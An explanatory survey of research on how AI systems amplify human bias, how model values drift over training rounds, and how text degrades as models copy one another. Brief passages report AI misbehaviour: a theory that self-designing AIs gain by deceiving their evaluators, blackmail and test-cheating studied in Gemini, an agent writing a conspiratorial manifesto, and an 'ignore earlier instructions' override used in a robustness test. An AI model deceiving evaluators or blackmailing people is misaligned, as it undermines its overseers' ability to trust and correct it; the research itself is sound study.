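*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports experiments with 1,401 participants that tested whether people pick up an amplified bias. In the first experiment, 50 people saw 100 groups of twelve faces for half a second each and judged whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Half of the groups were more sad, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time.

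The researchers then trained an image-recognition network on these 5,000 answers and tested it on 300 new groups of faces, where it answered "more sad" 65% of the time. To find out why, they trained it again on labels with different amounts of noise. In the table, a lean is how many percentage points "more sad" was above 50%.

| Training labels | Labels that were correct | Lean in the labels | Network's correct answers | Network's lean |
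|---|---|---|---|---|
| True labels | 100% | 0 | 96% | 1 |
| True labels with 3% switched | 97% | 3 | 94% | 3 |
| People's answers | 63% | 3 | 66% | 15 |
| Random labels with a slight lean | 50% | 3 | 50% | 50 |

With nearly perfect labels, the network reproduced the 3-point lean without amplifying it. With random labels, its output was "more sad" every time, the jump from 53–47 to 100–0 worked out above. Training on people's fairly noisy answers produced a result in between. The network was slightly more accurate than the people it learned from, so a gain in accuracy doesn't rule out a stronger bias.

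A new group of 50 people first did the task alone and answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time. They then did it with the network. For each group of faces, they gave an answer, saw the network's answer and could change their own. They changed it in 33% of the cases where the network disagreed. The main measure was their first answer, given before they saw the network's. "More sad" made up 56% of these first answers on average, rising from 51% in the first block of trials to 61% in the last. People had therefore learned the network's bias and were applying it to new faces, though they stayed below the network's 65%.

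In another version, people took the network's place. They studied the first group's answers and then judged new faces, answering "more sad" 55% of the time, which was not reliably different from the original 53%. Another group that worked with these people's answers did not become more biased.

The researchers also mislabelled the source of the answers shown to participants. When they presented the network's answers as another person's, participants' share of "more sad" answers rose from 50.5% to 55.3% between the first and last blocks. When they presented human answers as an AI's, it rose from 49% to 54.6%. So both the content of the answers and the belief that they came from an AI contributed. The label had a particularly large effect on how often participants changed their answers after a disagreement. They changed 32% of them when they disagreed with a person they took for an AI, and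 17% when they disagreed with an AI they took for a person.

In another experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of a cloud of moving dots was moving to the right. They worked with an accurate program, one that overestimated by about 25 percentage points, and one that made random errors. After working with the accurate program, their average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 points. With the biased program, their average bias to the right grew from 0.6 to 2.7 points. People thought the accurate program had influenced them more than the biased one, but by the researchers' measure the two effects were equal in size.

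Glickman and Sharot also tested a social judgement. When they asked Stable Diffusion for pictures of a financial manager, 85% of the results showed White men, though only 44% of financial managers in the United States are men of any race. Before and after seeing some of these pictures, 100 participants repeatedly chose which of six people, a man and a woman from each of three racial groups, was most likely to be a financial manager. They chose White men 32.4% of the time before seeing the pictures and 38.2% after. In a control group that saw abstract patterns instead, the rate went from 28.4% to 27.3%. This task is closer to a real stereotype than judging sad faces is, but it tests only the pictures' influence on people. The pictures overrepresented White men relative to the workforce, but Seshadri and colleagues' results suggest that much of this bias could come directly from the training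 images.

The researchers do not know how long any of these changes last.

### People can amplify bias without AI

Hardy, Thompson and colleagues (2023) found in *Resampling reduces bias amplification in experimental social networks* that people can strengthen a bias as they pass it on, although the human-only result might suggest otherwise. Their participants judged whether a picture had more green or more blue dots. Everyone earned money for correct answers, and some also earned money for every dot of one colour, whatever they answered. The extra payment still biased them towards choosing that colour. Working alone, they chose it 56.2% of the time. When groups of eight saw how the previous group of eight had judged the same picture, the figure rose to 61.8%. Accuracy also rose, from 60.8% to 64.6%.

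Hardy and colleagues explain both increases with one model, in which people treat other people's answers as evidence:

log odds of answering green = *a*(*k* − *n*/2) + evidence from the picture + own bias.

Here *k* of *n* earlier participants chose green, and *a* reflects how much people trust them. If people assume others are right 60% of the time, six votes out of eight for green multiply the odds of green by about 5 (1.5⁴). This update would be reasonable if the votes were unbiased. But when green also paid the earlier participants more, some of their votes reflect the payment, and each new group adds its own bias to the bias it inherits. Real evidence accumulates in the same way, so accuracy improves too.

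This points to a remedy called resampling. The researchers estimated each participant's bias and used the estimates to change which answers were passed on. Each answer received a weight of *p*/*q*, where *q* is the probability that this participant would give it and *p* is its probability in a broader population. If a participant with a strong green bias answers "blue", the answer gets a high weight because it is informative. In a second experiment, with 2,464 people, participants chose the paying colour 54.0% of the time alone, 56.7% in ordinary networks and 54.5% with resampling. Their accuracy was 57.4%, 63.0% and 62.1%, respectively. Resampling therefore removed most of the extra bias and kept most of the benefit of sharing information. It also worked when more biased people were more likely to have their answers passed on.

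The two human experiments differ in ways that could explain their results. In Hardy and colleagues' experiment, participants shared a financial motive and saw the combined votes of eight people on the same picture. In the faces experiment, people learned from one person's answer at a time. Together, the results suggest that AI can amplify a bias in conditions where people don't, though people can amplify bias too. Hardy and colleagues tested only small, simple networks and warn that resampling may work less well on subjects tied to people's identities.

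### Advice can also reverse a stereotype

Biased advice can move people towards a stereotype or away from it. In *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction*, Allan, Azcona and colleagues (2025) ran four experiments in which 782 participants looked at photographs of strangers and picked the character traits that seemed to fit. Working alone, participants tended to choose stereotypically male traits for men and stereotypically female ones for women. They then did the task with recommendations they believed came from an AI.

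Stereotyped advice strengthened participants' bias. Advice that went against the stereotype reversed the bias, so people chose typically male traits more often for women than for men. But the stereotyped advice was more persuasive. In the second experiment, participants' bias was 46% as large as the bias in the stereotyped advice, but only 29% as large as the bias in the opposite advice. People were especially reluctant to accept typically female traits for men.

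In the last two experiments, GPT-3.5 turned the chosen traits into short character descriptions. These descriptions were better than bare recommendations at getting people to go against a stereotype. Neutral descriptions removed the participants' bias when they mostly used the original trait words, but not when GPT-3.5 could choose its own words.

The researchers chose the direction of the bias, so the experiments do not show how biased GPT-3.5's advice would be in ordinary use. The advice also stayed on the screen while people made their choices, so some may simply have followed it. Glickman and Sharot, by contrast, found a bias in answers that people gave before seeing the AI's.

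### From sad faces to moral norms

The faces task has a correct answer, and the bias is an error that more accurate labels would remove. With a moral norm, researchers usually have to compare a model with its data or with what people say. The network was also small, learned a single task from 5,000 noisy answers and always gave a definite answer. A language model learns from far more text and can sample its answers, so the increase from 53% to 65% doesn't show how large the effect would be in a chatbot. The mechanism still applies to any program that always chooses the likelier of two contested answers.

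Moral dilemmas provide more direct evidence. *The moral machine experiment on large language models* (Takemoto, 2024) asked models whom a self-driving car should save in an unavoidable crash. Like people, the models generally preferred humans to pets and more lives to fewer, but their preferences tended to be more uncompromising. Models that always chose the likelier answer could produce this result, because they would turn a moderate majority among people into near unanimity. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) found that models favoured inaction over action more strongly than people did. Models also tended to answer "no", a bias most people lack. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports that the chat version of Llama 3.1 showed these biases but the version without post-training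 did not. That points to post-training as the cause, though the post-training examples may have favoured caution, in which case the model inherited the bias from them rather than amplifying it.

Both studies compare models with people, not with training data, so they do not measure amplification directly. The measurements can also be fragile. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that relabelling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could change a model's answers. The differences between models and people also do not clearly grow over time. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (2025) tested 52 models and found that the larger ones were relatively close to human judgements, and that updates to a model did not reliably bring it closer.

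In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) trained GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 on everyday decisions in which two cultural values, such as individual freedom and loyalty to a group, led to different but reasonable choices. The training always favoured one side. The models soon chose that side on nearly all new questions, including those about work and family, topics the training had left out. With more training, they also became worse at taking the other side when asked to, mostly because they could no longer recognise which answer expressed it. Extra training in recognising the two sides restored much of this ability.

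Except in some reward-based runs, where the researchers reversed 25% or 45% of the preferences, the training examples were completely one-sided, so the models could not be more biased than their data. The results show how widely a value can spread from a narrow set of questions. Together with the arithmetic of rewards, they suggest that the view of a slim majority of raters could become a model's standard answer on many subjects, and that users who disagree might find it hard to get a different one.

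## Value drift: change by chance and change by selection

A model can amplify a bias in a single round of training, but value drift builds up over many rounds, as developers retrain a model or train new ones on text that older ones wrote. Some of the change comes from chance in which answers the next model learns from, and some comes from a preference for certain answers. A larger sample reduces the effect of chance but not the effect of a preference, so the two need different remedies.

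### Four meanings of "drift"

Geneticists use "drift" for changes that happen only because some individuals, by luck, leave more offspring than others. We always call this "random drift" here.

In AI safety, "value drift" often means that a system has departed from the values its developers intended, so the term implies criticism. *Value Drifts* uses it neutrally, for any shift in the values a model expresses during training, and the term is neutral here too.

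A model can also change during one long conversation or task. Its weights stay the same, but it keeps reading its own earlier output. A reader's comment on a post by Google DeepMind researchers gives one anecdotal example from AI Village, where AI agents work on long-running tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro became increasingly conspiratorial and wrote a manifesto about a hostile intelligence manipulating its environment. Such a change ends with the task unless saved notes or published text preserve it. This kind of drift matters most in communities of agents that keep reading one another's messages.

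The economist Robin Hanson uses "cultural drift" in another sense. In *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson argues that today's cultures change faster internally than they did centuries ago, face weaker selection and differ less from one another. Their norms may therefore move away from what helps a culture survive, and Hanson cites falling fertility as a consequence. Hanson thinks AI minds would probably face much stronger selection, because people could copy them so quickly that the AIs' wages would fall to subsistence level. But strict human control might keep them from forming their own cultures, and then the drift would continue. This drift can have definite causes, such as people's admiration for cultural activists, so it isn't random drift. Calling it maladaptive means judging norms by whether they help a culture survive.

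### Random drift

The standard model of random drift is the Wright–Fisher model from population genetics. Each generation has *N* members, and each new member copies one member of the previous generation, picked at random. Suppose that 50 people out of 100 put honesty before tact. The expected number in the next generation is again 50, but the standard deviation is 5, so 45 or 55 would be unremarkable. If the number turns out to be 55, the following generation starts from 55, with no tendency to return to 50. Eventually everyone holds the same view. A view's chance of taking over equals its current share, so a view that one person in 100 holds has a 1% chance of taking over without any advantage.

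Variety shrinks at a predictable rate. Let *H* be the chance that two randomly chosen members of the population differ. Two members of the new generation copied the same parent with probability 1/*N*, and then they must agree. Otherwise they copied different parents, who differ with probability *H*. So

*H* in the next generation = (1 − 1/*N*) × *H*.

With *N* = 100, variety falls by 1% per generation and halves in about 69 generations. With *N* = 10 it halves in fewer than 7, and with *N* = 10,000 it takes about 6,900. The formula assumes that nobody comes up with new views, which would add variety back.

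Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza and Marcus Feldman adapted the model from genes to culture. *Stochasticity in cultural evolution* explains that in their version, people can learn from others besides their parents. This includes the important case for AI, in which one teacher has many pupils.

### What plays the part of *N* when a model has millions of copies?

A large population can drift as fast as a small one, so geneticists calculate an effective population size, the size of a Wright–Fisher population that would drift at the same rate. Deffner, Kandler and Fogarty (2022) calculate this for cultural traits in *Effective population size for culturally evolving traits*. For a population of constant size *N*, the effective size is (*N* − 1)/σ², where σ² is the variance in how many learners each member passes a trait to. If only *R* members serve as role models, the effective size is *R*, however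 many people learn from them.

A brief drop in population size can also have a lasting effect. Deffner and colleagues imagine a population of 1,000 that fell to 10 members ten generations ago and then recovered. Its effective size is about 92, so it has drifted more than a stable population of 500.

A million running copies of one model share the same weights. If a company trains its next model on their answers, the new model has only one teacher, so *N* is 1 when counting models rather than copies. Every copy inherits any chance result of the teacher's training, such as an effect of the order of its data, and the next model may inherit it too.

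A single model can still contain variety, for example by putting honesty first in 70% of its answers and tact first in the rest. Whether both survive depends on how much text the next model learns from. In *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, Riis (2026) proves that the match with genetics is exact in a simple case. A program learns only how common each word is and writes *M* new words at those rates, and a successor learns from the new text alone. The word frequencies then follow the Wright–Fisher model, with *M* in place of *N*. If each text is 100,000 words long, a word that appears once has about a 37% chance of vanishing in the next generation, and it can't return.

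Keeping some of the old text slows this down. If each generation replaces only a quarter of the text, the variance per generation is 44% of what it is under full replacement. But a word's chance of eventually disappearing stays the same, because the program still adds nothing new.

Riis also ran the loop on the novels of Arthur Conan Doyle and Jane Austen and the works of Charles Darwin, with a program that predicts each word from the two before it. After twelve generations of full replacement, 47% of Doyle's vocabulary survived, but only 21% of the three-word sequences. With a quarter replaced each generation, 86% of the vocabulary and 72% of the sequences survived. The pattern was similar for Austen and Darwin. An unusual moral view takes several words to state, so it probably behaves more like a phrase than a word and may be lost sooner than the vocabulary figures suggest.

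Modern language models can generalise to sentences they have never seen, so they may lose rare material more slowly than Riis's program does. *Break Step* (2026) runs a similar loop on language models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. In each generation, a model continues 4,200 prompts, a filter keeps 2,100 of the continuations, and a fresh copy of the original model learns from those. Each generation passes on only those 2,100 texts, so they limit *N*, however many copies of the model wrote them. The range of words shrank much faster in some models than in others. Because the filter picks texts by quality, selection may have caused some of this loss.

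### Selection, term by term

As a rule of thumb, chance outweighs selection when a variant's relative advantage is smaller than 1/*N*. In a population of 100, chance mostly determines the fate of an answer that later models copy 0.5% more often than its rivals. With a million independent texts, the same advantage would almost certainly lead the answer to replace its rivals. Selection therefore probably matters more than chance for models that learn from very large collections.

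The Price equation, which George Price published in the 1970s, splits any change in a population's average into a part due to selection and a remainder:

change in average *z* = Cov(*w*, *z*) + average of (*w* × Δ*z*).

Here *z* is a trait, such as how much risk an answer recommends on a scale from 0 to 1. The relative fitness *w* is the number of copies an answer leaves divided by the average number. Δ*z* is the difference in *z* between an answer and what the next generation learns from it. *Studying Language Change Using Price Equation and Pólya-urn Dynamics* points out that the equation applies to learning and culture as well as genes.

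Suppose that a model writes six answers with risk scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.4, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.8, an average of 0.5. A judge keeps the 0.8 and one of the 0.6s as training examples. Each kept answer goes from a sixth of the pool to half of it, so its *w* is 3, and the others have a *w* of 0. The covariance is the average of *w* × *z* minus the product of the two averages:

(3 × 0.8 + 3 × 0.6)/6 − 1 × 0.5 = 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2.

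This is simply the average of the kept answers minus the average of them all. Breeders call it the selection differential, *S*.

Suppose that the model, after training on the two answers, scores 0.65 on new questions instead of 0.7. The second term is then −0.05, and the total change is 0.15. *Price's equation made clear* describes this term, usually called transmission, as covering every change that doesn't come from some variants becoming more frequent. For a language model, it could include imperfect learning and the influence of its earlier training.

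The Price equation is bookkeeping and holds for any population, so it can't predict anything by itself. The breeder's equation makes a prediction:

*R* = *h*² × *S*.

*R*, the response, is the change in the next generation's average, and *h*², heritability, is the fraction of the selection differential that the next generation keeps. In the example, *h*² is 0.15/0.2, or 0.75. If the next judge's choices produce an *S* of 0.1, the average should rise by 0.075, provided heritability stays at 0.75.

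Selection also requires the answers to differ in score. If all six had the same score, *S* would be zero no matter how strong the judge's preference was.

### Breeding a value into a model

A five-week project in 2026 on "value dynamics" tested this arithmetic on two open-weight models, Qwen3-4B and OLMo-3-7B. The researcher first trained each model to have a trait, either a preference for risky gambles or a tendency to write insecure code. The model then went through repeated rounds of training. In each round, it wrote six answers to every prompt, a judge compared each answer with an alternative and kept the two it preferred, and the model trained on those. The researcher tested the model on separate prompts between rounds, and varied the judge and the sources of the answers between runs.

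For the gambling models, the value was the share of answers in which the model chose the risky gamble. The other models answered three fixed questions about their own coding habits, and the original model, before any of this training, rated how insecure those answers were from 0 to 1. The second measure therefore covers only how a model describes its code, since nobody checked the code itself.

The researcher measured spread and agreement within each set of six answers. Spread is the standard deviation of the answers' scores on the value. Agreement is the correlation between those scores and the judge's preferences, so it is 1 if the judge consistently favours riskier answers and −1 if it consistently favours safer ones. Multiplying spread by agreement should give the selection differential.

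| What the researcher predicted | Result | Result if assuming no change |
|---|---|---|
| Value after the next round, from the average of the kept answers | average error 0.081 (340 rounds) | 0.128 |
| Gap between the kept answers and all six, from spread × agreement | accounts for 80% of the variation (367 rounds) | – |
| Value at the end of a run, from first-round measurements | average error 0.118 | 0.431 |

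The one-round rule assumes a heritability of 1, meaning that the model ends up exactly where the kept answers are. It predicts only modestly better than assuming no change, partly because most of the movement came early in a run, so many rounds changed little. This is also why the forecast for the whole run has a much larger advantage over assuming no change. Its error rose only from 0.100 after one round to 0.130 after four, while the error from assuming no change rose from 0.31 to 0.43.

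The forecast leaves out how strict the judge is, and a calculation that isn't part of the experiment suggests why it still works. Breeders often write *S* = *i* × agreement × spread, where the selection intensity *i* is how far above average the kept candidates are on the judge's own scale, in standard deviations. If those scores follow a bell curve, the best of six is on average 1.27 standard deviations above the mean and the next best 0.64, so keeping two gives an *i* of about 0.95, and leaving it out hardly changes the forecast. In the worked example the spread is 0.19, so a judge with perfect agreement should produce a gap of about 0.19, and the actual gap was 0.2. If a judge kept only the single best answer, *i* would be 1.27 and the forecast would be about a fifth too low. This is only an approximation, because individual answers about gambles are either risky or safe, which is far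 from a bell curve.

The runs also drifted randomly. The researcher added noise to the forecast from three sources, which were measuring the value from a limited number of answers, the judge's choices, and training. The simulated runs then changed direction about as often as the real ones (1.22 times per run against 1.20) and ended about as widely scattered. The ranges meant to contain 80% of the final values contained 89%, so they were slightly too wide.

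Two interventions suggest that spread and agreement cause the change rather than just predict it. In one run, the six answers had become so similar that the value had stopped changing. Adding answers from the original model restored the spread, and the value began to move towards the judge's preference. In another run, the taste for risk had climbed almost to the top of the scale. The researcher replaced the judge with a rule that always favoured the safest answer, which set agreement to −1, and the value fell. Each intervention was tried only once.

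The loops were short, the models were small by current standards, and there were few traits. Agreement also changed during the runs, because the judge received different answers as the model changed. In one set of runs that differed only in their random seed, which fixes the program's chance choices, some went up and others went down. A small chance difference early on can therefore determine the direction of selection later, and a forecast that holds agreement fixed will miss this effect.

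### When the score is noisy or wrong

Developers also use loops that rewrite a model's instructions or memory and keep a new version if it scores better. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) models these loops. A test with *n* questions can only detect differences larger than about √(*v*/*n*), where *v* is the variance of the difference between two versions on one question. Measured variances ranged from about 0.03 to 0.2, and at 0.1 the limit for a 100-question test is about 3 percentage points. If several versions really differ by one point, a loop that keeps the best scorer on such a test is mostly choosing a lucky one, so any change in the model's values that comes with it spreads largely by chance.

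An accurate score can still favour the wrong thing. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) considers AI systems that design their own successors while people decide how much computing power each line gets, and this allocation is the system's fitness. If successors were exact copies, average fitness would rise every generation by the variance in fitness divided by its average. If half the systems had a fitness of 1 and half had 3, the average would rise from 2 to 2.5. But a system can design a successor very unlike itself, so changes between systems and their successors (the transmission term) can outweigh selection, and fitness may even fall. Harris proves that fitness reaches the highest attainable level if it has an upper limit and every system has at least some fixed chance of producing a line of descendants just like itself.

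Harris shows that if fitness depends on people's judgement, and deceiving the evaluators increases it, evolution will favour deception along with capability. Rewarding performance on objective tests could reduce this risk, though values are hard to test that way. The model is purely theoretical and leaves out communication between AI systems.

### When values change during post-training

An ordinary training run also changes a model's values step by step. *Value Drifts* asked models 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, at many points during post-training. GPT-4o then classified each answer as supporting the position in question, opposing it or staying neutral. The study defines drift magnitude as the change in the probability of a stance over a training stage, and drift time as the fraction of the stage that passes before that probability nears its highest or lowest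 point.

Fine-tuning changed values early, and the direction depended on the examples. When a small Llama 3 model was trained on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, its probability of giving a neutral answer on immigration rose by 0.38 within the first 9% of training. When the same model was trained on Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions and answers, its probability of giving a supportive answer rose by 0.15, and its probability of giving a neutral one hardly rose. About 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral, and 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive. The people who built these collections wanted to teach models to follow instructions and probably did not think about immigration.

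Later preference tuning mostly had smaller effects, though one method raised support on climate questions by 0.27. The answers in ordinary preference pairs differ mainly in style and length, so training has little variation in values to select from. To test this explanation, the researchers had another language model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, write pairs of answers with opposite stances for 9,453 prompts. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which uses a reward model and penalises change, still barely changed the model's values. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from the pairs without a separate reward model, raised support for immigration by 0.53 when support was the preferred stance. When opposition was preferred, DPO moved the model only part of the way towards opposition.

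Much larger models show a similar pattern. In 2026 Google DeepMind's interpretability team took versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had only been through pretraining and fine-tuned them without reinforcement learning. On tests of moral dilemmas, harmful requests and cheating at programming tasks, the resulting models behaved much like the finished products. The team warns that this may not hold for other model families or future versions of Gemini. Automatic raters scored the behaviour, and they raised many false alarms on real user prompts.

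A follow-up from Google DeepMind reports that deleting the fine-tuning examples that show a trait is often surprisingly ineffective at removing it. The follow-up examines negative emotion, confusion about dates, and blackmail in a contrived test, all in Gemini. This finding limits the rule from the value dynamics experiment that a model moves to the average of the answers it trains on. Deleting examples changes what developers select, but a model can also keep a trait from pretraining or learn it from examples that don't obviously show it.

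In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested how easily further training can undo a value. They used survey questions that two groups of Americans, such as Democrats and Republicans, mostly answered differently. They trained three base models on eleven mixtures of the two groups' answers, with one group's share ranging from 0% to 100%. On the topics in the training data, all five sequences of training methods made the models lean more strongly toward one group than the data did. Having the models reason before answering removed most of this excess.

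The researchers then retrained Llama 3.1 models that already leaned towards one party. A second round of fine-tuning on a roughly even mixture brought every model back to the middle. With DPO, an even mixture left the models close to where they had started, and strongly partisan ones needed a clear majority of opposing answers to return to the middle. Some sequences that included group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning, couldn't restore balance with any mixture. GRPO learns by comparing several of the model's own answers, so it has almost nothing to learn from when those answers are all the same. The value dynamics run that got stuck had the same problem.

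Two models that express the same values on a survey can also differ in how firmly they hold them. Liu and colleagues compared models that all favoured Democratic answers after two stages of training. When a prompt told them to ignore earlier instructions and give the Republican answer, models that had been neutral after the first stage switched on 39% of the questions where they had agreed with Democrats, compared with 14% for those that had leaned Democratic and only 2% for those that had leaned Republican. But when the researchers weakened the changes from the second stage, the models that had leaned Republican reverted on 59% of the questions, compared with 1% for those that had been Democratic throughout. Testing a finished model's answers would miss this difference, so developers who want to know how its values might change also need a record of how it got them.

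## Copying from model to model

In a transmission chain, each learner, such as an AI model, learns from the output of the one before it. Linguists call this process iterated learning, since a language survives only if each generation learns it from people who learned it themselves. Values can change along the chain even if no judge selects among the answers, because learners fill the gaps in what they see with their own expectations.

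### Where a chain of learners settles

Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, analyzed chains of learners who all follow Bayes' rule. Each learner starts with a prior, the probability it gives each hypothesis before seeing any evidence. It adjusts these probabilities according to how well each hypothesis fits the evidence, picks one hypothesis at random according to the new probabilities, and uses it to produce evidence for the next learner. If all the learners share the same prior, the probability that a learner late in the chain picks a given hypothesis approaches that hypothesis's prior probability, whatever evidence the first learner saw.

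Take a chain in which each learner decides whether honesty or tact matters more. The prior is 0.7 for honesty and 0.3 for tact. Each learner sees one example of the previous learner's behaviour, which matches that learner's view 80% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the probability of honesty is

after an honest example: 0.7 × 0.8 / (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2) = 0.903

after a tactful example: 0.7 × 0.2 / (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8) = 0.368.

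A learner whose teacher put honesty first therefore switches to tact with probability 0.8 × 0.097 + 0.2 × 0.632, or about 0.204. A learner whose teacher put tact first switches to honesty with probability 0.2 × 0.903 + 0.8 × 0.368, or about 0.475. The chain settles at 70% honesty, where switches in both directions balance because 0.7 × 0.204 and 0.3 × 0.475 are both about 0.143. The first learner's influence fades because its evidence enters the chain only once, while every learner applies the prior. Even if the first learner puts tact first, the second has a 48% chance of putting honesty first, the third 63% and the fourth 68%.

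The outcome changes if learners always pick the likelier hypothesis instead of sampling. With the same prior, an honest example always leads to honesty and a tactful one to tact. Learners switch 20% of the time in either direction, so the chain settles at an even split between the two and the original leaning disappears. With a prior of 0.85, honesty is still the likelier hypothesis (59%) after a tactful example, so every learner chooses it and the chain never switches. The change happens at a prior of 0.8, where the prior is exactly as strong as the evidence.

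Picking the likelier answer therefore exaggerates a leaning only when the leaning, rather than the evidence, decides the answer. A weak prior can be enough if much of the evidence is uninformative. Suppose that half of the examples fit both views equally well, so a learner who sees one of them relies on the prior and picks honesty. By Griffiths and Kalish's formula, the chain then settles at 86% honesty, whether the prior is 0.51 or 0.79. *Culture and biology in the origins of linguistic structure* (Kirby, 2017) describes a similar model in which learners prefer regular grammar. The strength of the preference made no difference to the final languages, but the languages became more regular when each learner saw less data.

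Griffiths and Kalish use "prior" for everything that makes one conclusion easier to reach than another, whether or not it is innate, so a language model's prior would include whatever pretraining and post-training have left in its weights. *Iterated Learning* (Kalish, 2007) tested the prediction on people, each of whom learned a relation between two quantities from the previous person's answers. The chains of learners settled on relations that people find natural, typically a straight rising line.

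The proof also assumes that all learners share a prior, but models from different companies may have different priors. *Interindividual Variation Refuses to Go Away* describes work by Navarro and colleagues on chains that mix learners with different biases. It uses the phrase "extremists win" to sum up their finding that the stronger biases tended to prevail.

### When models retell one another's texts

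Text can pass along a chain without any retraining if one model's output becomes the next one's prompt. Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023), in *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, ran five such experiments with ChatGPT-3, using stories from earlier studies of people. Like people, the model favoured five kinds of information:

- details that fit gender stereotypes
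- negative details
- social information
- information about threats
- details that contradict ordinary biology.

A story about a male nurse could lose the detail that he is male as models retell it to one another, even if no single model has a strong stereotype.

*Humans create more novelty than ChatGPT when asked to retell a story* found that the emotions in retold stories stayed stable, which seems to conflict with the preference for negative details. The results may differ because Acerbi and Stubbersfield measured how much of the original information survived, while the later study had 1,068 people rate the emotions in whole retellings, including anything new. A reteller could keep the negative details and add enough positive material to balance them.

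Both studies follow specific stories. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) looked for general tendencies by running much longer chains of 50 steps. They used six models and 20 starting texts, such as scientific abstracts, and repeated each chain five times. At each step, a model rephrased the text it received, took inspiration from it, or continued it, depending on the chain. They measured four properties of the text at each step: toxicity (how likely a classifier rated it to be rude or disrespectful), positivity, length, and difficulty (the years of schooling needed to read it).

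They were looking for attractors, states towards which repeated copying moves texts from many different starting points. To find them, they fitted a straight line to each property:

value at the end = *I* + *s* × value at the start.

If *s* is 0, the starting text makes no difference to the result, and if *s* is 1, differences between starting texts survive in full. The attractor's strength is 1 − *s*. Its position is *I*/(1 − *s*), the value that another 50 steps would leave unchanged. For example, if positivity is scored from −1 to 1, with an *I* of 0.48 and an *s* of 0.2, the attractor is at 0.6 and has a strength of 0.8. A gloomy text at −0.5 would move towards it and end at 0.38, and a cheerful one at 0.9 would end at 0.66.

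Toxicity had the strongest attractors and soon fell almost to zero. The attractors for length depended on the model. On average, GPT-3.5 shortened texts and GPT-4o mini lengthened them. Attraction was stronger under open instructions than under tight ones. It was strongest when models continued a text, weaker when they took inspiration from it, and weakest when they rephrased it. An instruction to preserve the meaning leaves less room for a model's own tendencies. Kirby describes a similar result with people, who copied a drawing either with the original in view or from memory. Only the drawings copied from memory became simpler along the chain.

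In one comparison, Mistral 7B's texts were at first less toxic than Llama 3 8B's, but after nine steps Llama's were much less toxic. Developers who test only single answers could therefore choose the wrong model for a job that involves many steps.

By this definition, an attractor exists whenever *s* lies between −1 and 1, so Perez and colleagues unsurprisingly found one in every condition. An attractor's strength and position are more informative than its existence. The four properties describe tone and style more than values. For example, a text can become more polite without a change in the position it expresses on immigration, although making an angry complaint more polite may weaken it.

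Texts can also settle in one respect and keep changing in another. In *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) had models rephrase single sentences 50 times. When the program always chose the most likely next word, most chains soon repeated themselves. Qwen2.5, for example, alternated between "We begin with a prologue" and "We start with a prologue". With sampling, the chains produced many more different sentences. Sentences still recurred when GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek V4 Flash took turns rephrasing at every step. *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs* reports a related loss of variety in loops that turn descriptions into pictures and back.

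### Model collapse

The models in these text chains stay the same. If each model instead trains on the previous model's output, model collapse can follow: rare material disappears, and the outputs become less varied and eventually worse. Shumailov and colleagues made the term widely known with a 2024 paper in *Nature*. Part of the loss comes from the random drift that Riis described.

The settings that developers use to generate text can also make a minority view rarer with each round of copying, even if no one dislikes the view. At a temperature of 0.8, a view that a model would otherwise express 10% of the time appears in only about 6% of its answers. If each new model learns the previous model's proportion exactly and generates at the same temperature, the figure falls to 1.4% after three rounds and 0.1% after five.

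Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, used iterated learning to predict what a model loses first. Their chains started from 50,000 passages of ordinary text. In each of ten generations, the current model wrote 50,000 new passages, and the researchers fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on them. Only the text passed from one generation to the next, and every model began with the same leanings, as in Griffiths and Kalish's proof. The generating models were Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, both from 2023.

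As the theory predicts, rarer forms disappeared before common ones, at rates that closely matched data on people. Verbs became more regular in English, German and Turkish. Constructions whose use depends on the social situation disappeared before basic sentence structures did.

Guo and colleagues' most distinctive prediction was that compositionality, here the extent to which sentences with similar meanings also have similar structures, would first rise and then fall. They expected the rise because regular patterns are easier to learn, and the fall because nothing in the chain rewards a text for being understood. A general decline would only lower compositionality. It peaked at 0.47 by the third generation and fell to 0.31 by the tenth. Chains that started from artificially regular text also rose slightly, from 0.52 to 0.54, before falling to 0.33, so the early rise was not just the result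 of irregular starting data becoming more regular.

The researchers also tried keeping only 70% of the passages in each generation. Keeping the passages from which a reader could best recover the information sustained compositionality, but keeping a random selection did not. This suggests that a chain can stay useful if something outside it tests the text. It's less clear what the test should be for a moral view. A filter for clear and accurate writing might protect sentence structure while letting an unpopular view disappear. The experiment measured language, not values, so it supports only an analogy between rare constructions and minority views.

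### Fairness, and the case for keeping human data

Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024) studied the effect on social groups in *Fairness Feedback Loops*. They trained successive generations of models on data that included earlier models' outputs. Accuracy, fairness and the representation of minority groups could all decline, even when the original data were unbiased. A model's mistakes about a group become the next model's examples of that group, so later models learn them as if they were correct. The researchers also tested a remedy they call algorithmic reparation, and found that choosing training batches that represented the groups better reduced the unfairness.

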